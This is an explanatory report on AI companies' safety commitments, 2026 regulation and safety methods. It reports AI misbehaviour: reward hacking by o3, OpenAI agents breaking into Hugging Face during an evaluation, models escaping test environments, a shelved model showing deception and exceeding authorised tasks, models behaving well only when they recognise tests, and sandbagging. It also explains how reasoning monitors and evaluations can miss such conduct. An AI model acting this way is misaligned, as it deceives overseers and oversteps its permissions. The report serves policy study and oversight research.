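Other critics argue that a promise is worthless if a company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A pause commitment matters only when the company would rather continue, which is also when it has the most reason to change the text. This argument is a little overstated, because rewriting a promise also has drawbacks for the company. Anthropic's board has to approve each change, the company has to publish it, and people may trust its next promise less. A company will probably keep a promise when keeping it is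 less of a burden than changing it.

A company may accept a short delay to keep a safety promise. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its six-week delay, although one day's share price is weak evidence of what a delay costs. A pause lasting years would hurt a company far more than the embarrassment of rewriting its promise. The 2023 commitment was therefore least likely to hold if it required a long pause.

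Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively, but became more positive. They reasoned that if Anthropic had left its commitment to pause in place and honoured it, the company could have fallen behind. If it had left the commitment in place but used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and explain why. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

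They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulatory action, and they don't expect a Risk Report that admits to high risk to do the same. They also think the company could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. And if Anthropic believes one company can't solve the problem alone, they argue, it should campaign harder for regulation.

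### Learning or erosion?

Four questions help to separate a company that has learned something from one that has lowered its standards:

1. Did it publish a reason for the change?
2. Did the safeguards already in place stay?
3. Did it add something of equal force?
4. Did the change come just before a release that the old text would have blocked?

| Change | Reason published | Existing safeguards stayed | Equal force added | Release it would have blocked |
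|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's escape clause, April 2025 | Yes, for the revision as a whole | Yes, until OpenAI uses the clause | No | None known |
| Anthropic's insider footnote, May 2025 | Yes | Not applicable: ASL-3 was not yet in use | No | Possibly, later that month |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | None known at the time; possibly later ones |

The end of the pause commitment looks more like erosion than learning, even though Anthropic explained it unusually well. Risk Reports give outsiders more information than they had before, and the board and the Trust must sometimes approve them, but no finding requires the company to stop. Karnofsky may be right that the old promise was unrealistic. If so, the company learned what it was willing and able to do, but the public still lost a protection it had seemed to have.

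The timing of the insider footnote is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement shortly before it had to meet it. According to Karnofsky, some people had believed that ASL-3 security should stop even sophisticated employees who were authorised to use the model weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's explanation for the change is reasonable for biological weapons, but if the old text did require protection against those employees, keeping it might have forced the company to delay a model.

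A company can also avoid suspicious timing by acting early. Karnofsky wanted to rewrite the policy well before the old one forced a decision, partly because a last-minute change would have looked more like the start of a race to the bottom. But Anthropic's leaders already saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the most demanding thresholds within two years. It therefore helps to know when a company expected a promise to constrain it, as well as what it was about to release.

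Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in 34 months while releasing models frequently, so some changes were bound to fall close to a release by chance. Advance notice would make the timing easier to judge, since outsiders could object before a change took effect. Under version 3.4, however, Anthropic can publish a new policy on the day it takes effect.

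## Did companies keep their promises and the teams meant to carry them out?

AI companies have visibly kept about half of their promises to the White House. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent.

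### Scoring a vague promise

The companies made eight commitments: to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, report on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The commitments included no test for whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken directly from the text. For the commitment on societal risks, for instance, they checked whether each company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

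With 16 companies, that made 480 scores. A company got a 1 if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator, and a 0 if they didn't. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company could raise its score by publishing more.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, took the top six places, with at least 60 percent each. These were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They may take their promises more seriously than the other companies, but they also have more staff to write up what they do, and the scores don't show which of these explains their higher results.

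Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Three indicators covered this commitment: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. The 16 companies received 8 of a possible 48 positive scores, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, received none.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company can have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves, and it may have no right to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company. Some of the 16 companies largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

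A positive score can also mislead, because it shows only that a company published a document describing the right activity. The company may have done the work badly, or it might have done the same work without a promise. The true compliance rate could therefore be higher or lower than 53 percent.

The scope of the promises also complicates the question, because the July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Read literally, it did not cover a company whose models stayed slightly behind the leader's. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model.

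### Promises to publish

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, so any company that published nothing by then broke its promise. Late in 2025, Stelling and colleagues counted only twelve published frameworks, and two of those came from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16. The six original signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

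Most of these six were some way behind the leading developers, so their frameworks would probably have mattered less than OpenAI's or Google's. Inflection signed even though it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit, which suggests that signing committed a company to very little.

Publishing a framework was also weak evidence that it was good. The median of the SaferAI scores described earlier was 18 percent, while a company that copied the best of its peers on every point would have scored 54 percent. That gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them.

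| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance arrangements from other industries, whereas researchers are still developing ways to analyse AI risks. If so, companies could have closed the widest gap without scientific advances.

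xAI had only a draft framework ready for Paris. It promised a revised version within three months and took six. In the meantime, in July 2025, it released Grok 4, one of the most capable models in the world at the time, without a model card. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish the results with the release. The card appeared about six weeks later. If Hendrycks was right, xAI followed the norm of testing and broke the norm of publishing, and for those six weeks the public had only his word for it.

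Google had also been late with a report that spring. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. If that promise doesn't cover experimental releases, a company can release a model to the public and still postpone the report.

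Later evidence suggests that the leading companies pulled further ahead of the rest. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, December 2025) presents a scorecard in which independent experts graded eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored clearly higher than xAI, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Meta had been among the top six in the White House study, but that study measured whether a company had published evidence of an activity, while the experts also judged how thorough the activity was.

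The Future of Life Institute, which runs the scorecard, campaigns for binding AI rules, so it has an interest in finding that voluntary ones fail. The announcement's headline is about public commitments, but the text mostly compares companies with emerging global standards, which may require more than the companies promised. It also reports some progress, with five companies answering the institute's survey for the first time.

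### The 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a new voluntary accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the six. The text runs to less than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of checks:

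1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, and ensure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives everyone's reports.

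Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

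| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim only) |

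Wang and colleagues found that the main design fault of the 2023 commitments was the lack of any way to monitor them or tell the public what companies had done. They recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check the results. The new accord fixes some of these problems.

Monitoring has improved most. The accord assigns it to particular people inside and outside each company, and the task force returned to it about nine weeks after the signing. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had already told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The accord also targets the part of company frameworks where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap. If a company that had no internal audit now sets one up, that will be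 a real change.

The promises are only slightly more precise than before. If a company names its auditor, outsiders can check whether it hired one by 31 December. But it is unclear to them what would count as "robust" controls, and each company can set its own minimum standards. The accord fits its signatories better than the 2023 text did, since it concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same duties as OpenAI.

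The public still has little ability to check on companies. Companies have to announce their roadmaps, but auditors report to the board, and the published terms don't require anyone to release the findings. The auditors also have no deadline. The government may not fill the gap. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House said in August it had no plans to publish a separate framework for vetting new models before release. None of the four layers deals with the theft of model weights, the area where companies had shown the least evidence of keeping their 2023 promises.

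The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a reason for caution about the AI accord's auditors. The programme's outside auditors checked management practices rather than emissions, and made no measurable difference. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The deadlines add to the problem because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards. The auditor could use that month to push for demanding standards, or the company could write standards it already meets.

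### OpenAI's safety teams

The accord asks companies to set up internal safety teams, but several of them had closed such teams in the years before. The best-known was OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 and co-led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

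The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. As a hypothetical example, if the company had 100 units in 2023 and tripled its total each year, a team with 20 units would have 20 percent of the total at first, under 7 percent a year later, and about 2 percent the year after.

The team apparently never received even this amount. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to getting a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other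 research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment research but left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

That summer OpenAI told US senators that the 20 percent had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. This has some support in the 2023 announcement, where OpenAI said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the computing power there to aligning superintelligent AI, which is much narrower than safety in general. Computing power spent on a filter that blocks abusive images could count towards the later version of the promise but not the original. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check whether it kept either version.

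The team's research continued at OpenAI after the team was closed. Its best-known study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligent system. On language tasks, the stronger model often performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. In June 2024, a month after the closure, OpenAI published work on training models to find mistakes in other models' code. In September 2025, it published a study with the evaluation group Apollo Research on training models not to scheme against their users.

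So OpenAI's published alignment research did not collapse, but the company may have lost some capacity for long-term work, which a list of papers wouldn't show. A central team with guaranteed resources can spend years on a problem that no current product has, while staff spread across product and research groups are more likely to study the models the company is about to sell.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to do independent research. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Brundage wrote that neither was ready. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. In February 2026 it also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose six or seven members explained the company's mission to staff and the public. The newsletter Platformer reported that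 they had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI called the change routine. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist.

The Mission Alignment team was small and mostly did communication, so its closure is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety. The closure of the AGI Readiness team matters more because that team could tell executives things they might not want to hear. Outsiders can't tell whether executives got less of this advice afterward, because OpenAI never published most of it.

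Raising concerns is also not enough if executives don't act on them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, executives wanted faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks.

### Microsoft, Meta and Google

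Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Platformer reported that Microsoft moved most of the team to other groups in October 2022, leaving about seven people, and laid off the rest in March 2023. In a recorded meeting in October 2022, a manager told the team that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft was adding those models to its Bing search engine at the time, in competition with Google.

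Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI overall, and it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. It later reported that this number had grown from about 350 in 2023 to more than 400 in 2024, though many spent only part of their time on it. The company therefore didn't abandon the work, but a larger headcount elsewhere doesn't show that anyone took over the ethics team's job, which former members told Platformer had been to turn general rules into changes in products.

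Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to the division that builds generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development across the company. Within weeks it released Llama Guard, a model that screens users' prompts to a chatbot and its replies, along with tests for whether a model writes insecure code. These tools came from the product division, although they may have depended on work that began before the reorganisation. They mostly addressed the safety of Meta's language models, while the old team had studied fairness in all kinds of AI across the company.

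Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed new projects against the company's AI principles. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was splitting up the team of about 30 after its leader, Jen Gennai, had left. Most members moved to the trust and safety division, and Google said the change would help it extend the work. Four months later, Google DeepMind published its first safety framework. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It publicly cited global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI. Keeping the original review team would not by itself have preserved the norm, because the reviewers would have had to apply the new principles.

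Much of the staff and work remained at all three companies. The companies' argument for moving them has some merit, because engineers can fix problems more easily when a safety specialist works on the same product from the start. But the specialist then answers to a manager with a release date to meet. NASA's safety staff had much the same problem after the Challenger accident.

Research teams and review teams also lose different things when a company disperses them. Researchers can keep publishing from another department, and people outside can read the papers. A reviewer's most useful work may be getting the company to delay or change a product, which rarely leaves a public trace. The published record may therefore understate the harm from the closures. Under the accord's second layer, Google, Meta and OpenAI now promise to empower an internal team that checks whether safety controls work.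 Each had previously dispersed teams with related duties. The text leaves open whether that internal team will be independent of the people who build the models.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also held back a model because of safety tests. In late September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The next day, according to Rugaber and colleagues, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

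OpenAI gave up a planned release of a major product while its rivals carried on, which is better evidence of restraint than any framework. The decision also shows that more than two years after the Superalignment team closed, the company still had people who could find such a problem and executives who would act on it.

OpenAI made the decision under unusual pressure, though. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, it faced a class action over the incident, and its president was due at the White House the day after the news broke. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so holding it back served customers as well as safety. The delay was also short. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI would face a harder choice with a model that customers liked and that behaved well in every test except one of whether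 it would help make biological weapons.

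## Which safety methods went out of date when model building changed?

A company can keep a safety promise exactly and still protect nobody if the promised method no longer works. Each method depends on assumptions about how developers build models, and some of those assumptions have failed since 2019. A norm ends only when developers stop expecting one another to meet it, so it can outlast the method used to meet it. For instance, Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped being informative, but the company continued testing by other means.

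### Staged release

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it assumed that few other groups could build a comparable model. Former Brown students showed that this assumption was already weak by building their own version before OpenAI released its largest one.

The case for staged release has become weaker. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a gap of about three months. People need time between stages to study a model's effects on society, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, such research generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. With a three-month gap, a developer that copied GPT-2's nine-month schedule would spend most of it withholding capabilities that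 people could already get elsewhere.

Releasing the smallest version first also made sense only while small models were much weaker. Developers can now train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that the small model inherits much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

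The norm was to widen access gradually and learn from each step. Developers that keep their weights private still do this by staging access by audience, and they can block a user or add a filter after release. Developers of open-weight models have no good substitute, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed this. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to hold up better, though finding all of it is hard.

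### Alignment by human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human ratings relies on raters to tell good answers from bad ones. They often can when the answer is a paragraph of everyday advice, though Bengio and colleagues note that ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

Developers then added reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. Nobody has to read the answers, so developers can train on far more of them. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, was an early success. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how o1's score on a difficult mathematics benchmark rose with the amount of reinforcement learning.

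The drawback is that the model is rewarded for passing the check by any means, which can lead to what researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a programming task comes with 20 tests. A program that works will pass, but so will one that recognises the 20 inputs and prints the expected outputs, which a person reading the code would reject immediately. If the model's attempts to write a working program pass 30 percent of the time and this trick passes 90 percent of the time, the trick earns three times as much reward on average, and training makes it more common.

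Real models do similar things. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, o3 found the answer the scoring software had already computed and submitted it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated and concluded that they seemed to have done it mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. One might expect this behavior from models rewarded in training for scoring well, but that doesn't prove the training caused it.

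Developers still need human ratings for qualities that no program can score, such as tact, and researchers have been building tools that help raters notice errors. The norm of training a model to do what people want has also survived, but it probably protects less than it did, because people supervise least closely the training that teaches models to carry out long technical tasks. Developers can partly make up for this by checking a model's reasoning for signs of cheating, as long as the reasoning stays readable.

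### Thresholds set by training compute

According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers chose training compute as their criterion mainly because it makes potentially dangerous models easy to identify before anyone has tested them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. All three thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities come from its training.

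Reasoning models weaken that assumption because they can also improve by doing more computation when they answer. For example, a model that solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts has a 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent, chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the model's chance of success rises from 5 percent to about 99 percent with no extra training compute. A model can also use the extra computation to write a longer chain of thought or check its work.

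Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation. Multiplying answer-time computation by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or roughly five:

effective training compute = training compute × (increase in answer-time computation)^0.7

In his example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and then lets it use 10,000 times as much computation per answer. According to the formula, the model performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or 10^26.8, operations, which is well above both legal thresholds even though its actual training computation is well below them. To match a model at California's threshold, it would need about 720 times as much computation per answer. That figure is very uncertain because the studies behind the rule put the exponent (0.7 here) between 0.5 and 1, which gives a range of 100 to 10,000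 times.

But a model that never solves a problem gains nothing from more attempts, and many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra computation doesn't help. Ord thought developers were raising those plateaus quickly, and noted that OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest in mathematics, programming and other work where someone can verify the answer.

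*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways around the thresholds, all taken from earlier research. A developer can use more computation when the model answers, fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or expand a model it already has.

Training-compute thresholds cover more models every year. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first used that figure in a 2023 executive order, since revoked. Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, leading models would reach even a threshold set at ten times their current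 compute in about 20 months.

Lawmakers have kept the lines and added other conditions around them:

| Law | Line | What else decides whether a model or developer is covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission can add a model below the line, and a developer can argue that a model above it is less capable than the leaders |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; the strictest duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue |
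| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Amendments in March 2026 adopted California's wording and removed the coverage of distilled models |

California's broader count of computation includes reinforcement learning, which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists among the covered training steps, but it doesn't include computation at answer time. New York's amendments widened one loophole, because distilling a capable model no longer brings the resulting model under the law.

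The EU has the most flexible arrangement. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use its power to designate ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10^24 operations, as a systemic-risk model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or foreseeing that they will, and their duties continue while the Commission considers any objection.

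The Commission has been slower to change the threshold itself. Its research centre, the JRC (2025), published expert studies on compute thresholds, and some EU governments urged an update. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to one, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25 in October. California's first recommendations on its own definitions are due by 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing for the *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

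Adding answer-time computation to the count would cause a different problem, because the same model might be above the line when a laboratory uses it for a hard proof and below it when a student asks for a recipe. Ord points out that the law would then have to regulate uses of a model as well as the model itself. He suggests a lower line, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

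Others want a higher threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because leading models use around 10^27 and the rule could burden smaller developers. His concern about cost is reasonable, but a higher threshold would also leave out more of the models that can make up for modest training by using more computation when they answer.

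Training compute is therefore an ageing method, but it still identifies the developers with the largest training runs, who usually have the most capable models. Ansari considers it useful for a first screening but insufficient after that. The norm that the most capable models deserve the most scrutiny has, if anything, grown stronger, because several governments have written it into law.

### Testing once before release

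A developer that tests a model only once, just before release, assumes the model will behave the same way afterwards. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the people in the study and 50 percent for guessing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

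Running more tests doesn't solve this. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2 percent of real situations, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in those. A developer that runs 1,000 tests will see about 4 failures instead of 20. If it runs 10,000, it will see about 40 instead of 200, and will be more confident in an estimated failure rate that is still five times too low.

The other assumption was that danger begins at release. Companies often have a model for months before the public does. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it didn't plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Companies also use their models to build the next ones. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points to evidence that AI is speeding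 up development at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing a model just before release is too late to address any risk from that work.

Testing AI models can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

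Here new methods now serve the norm, and they require more of developers than the old method did. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) explains that the EU's code of practice requires companies to manage risk continuously throughout a model's life. SB 53 requires large developers to cover catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. In November 2026, California officials proposed independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

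Developers have also changed what they do when tests are inconclusive. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. This is a sensible response to weak tests, but it works only if the developer suspects a danger, and the developer has less reason to suspect one when a model hides an ability during testing.

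### Methods that carried over

Some methods survived these changes easily. Developers still red-team their models, train them to resist attacks, and use classifiers as filters. These methods work on a model's inputs and outputs, so they don't depend much on whether its abilities came from a larger training run, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. The custom among software researchers of reporting a flaw before publishing it lasted for a similar reason.

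A safety method can carry over to a new way of building models and still work poorly. Bengio and colleagues found that by 2025 attackers with ten tries could still get a model to follow malicious instructions about half the time. Developers therefore combine several safeguards. Two filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss only 1 percent if their failures were unrelated, but an attack that gets past one may well get past the other. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the filters.

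### Rules about methods and rules about outcomes

Lawmakers and companies can tie a rule to a method, such as counting training operations, or to an outcome, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe low. Rules about methods are easier to check. When California reviews its definitions, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires officials to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply to it, whether outsiders can verify the answer, and how simple the definition is. Compute meets all three criteria better than any measure of ability does. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators rely on the figures companies report and have no independent technical way to verify them.

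A rule about an outcome doesn't go out of date when developers change how they build models, but it can be nearly impossible to enforce. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets the standard. Anthropic's AI research threshold has the same weakness, since outsiders couldn't properly assess the company's decision that it had met the threshold.

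Lawmakers can also define an outcome too narrowly. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

SB 53 is mostly a compromise between the two kinds of rule. Companies choose their own methods and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach because the evidence it produces can inform later rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

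The compromise depends on whether officials can recognise when a method has stopped working, since the company using it may have little reason to tell them. California's November proposals would give the state more control by letting it set baseline standards for all AI companies. If those standards prescribe particular tests, they will go out of date as the compute thresholds have. An outdated threshold does less harm when officials use it only to choose which models to examine first, as in the EU, where evidence about a model's abilities can then override it.

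## Is the norm of keeping model reasoning readable surviving?

Overseers can read a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down, so a new way of building models could make the norm of readable reasoning obsolete. Competition also threatens the norm, because a company might get a more capable model by letting it do more of its reasoning without text. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raised both concerns.

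### Why models write out their reasoning

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers, each using the results of the one below. As a simplified example, a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps in sequence before it has to produce a token (a word or part of one). If a problem needs 5,000 steps in sequence, the model can't solve it in one pass, but it can write down intermediate results and read them back, finishing in 50 passes at best.

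In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) said that monitoring works because models' reasoning is readable and because models struggled to keep information out of it even when told to. He thought researchers had been lucky that models reason in ordinary language at all.

Reading the reasoning helps most when a model's actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its answers alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built three kinds of test to measure how much the reasoning reveals:

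- **Intervention.** Researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- **Process.** The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps it took.
- **Outcome.** The monitor has to predict something researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

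The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent gets 0.72, while one that flags everything gets 0. Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Access to the reasoning has also been useful in practice. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, noted that AI agents in recent incidents had left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs.

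OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, partly to keep that reasoning honest. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains why. A model rewarded only for its results has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. If trainers also penalised suspicious sentences, the model might learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. Hiding the reasoning from users was meant to reduce the pressure on OpenAI to supervise the text. It also made it harder for rivals to train their own models on the reasoning. Pachocki calls this a secondary reason, but it makes the norm easier to keep because it gives OpenAI a commercial interest in the precaution.

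### What the 2025 paper asked developers to do

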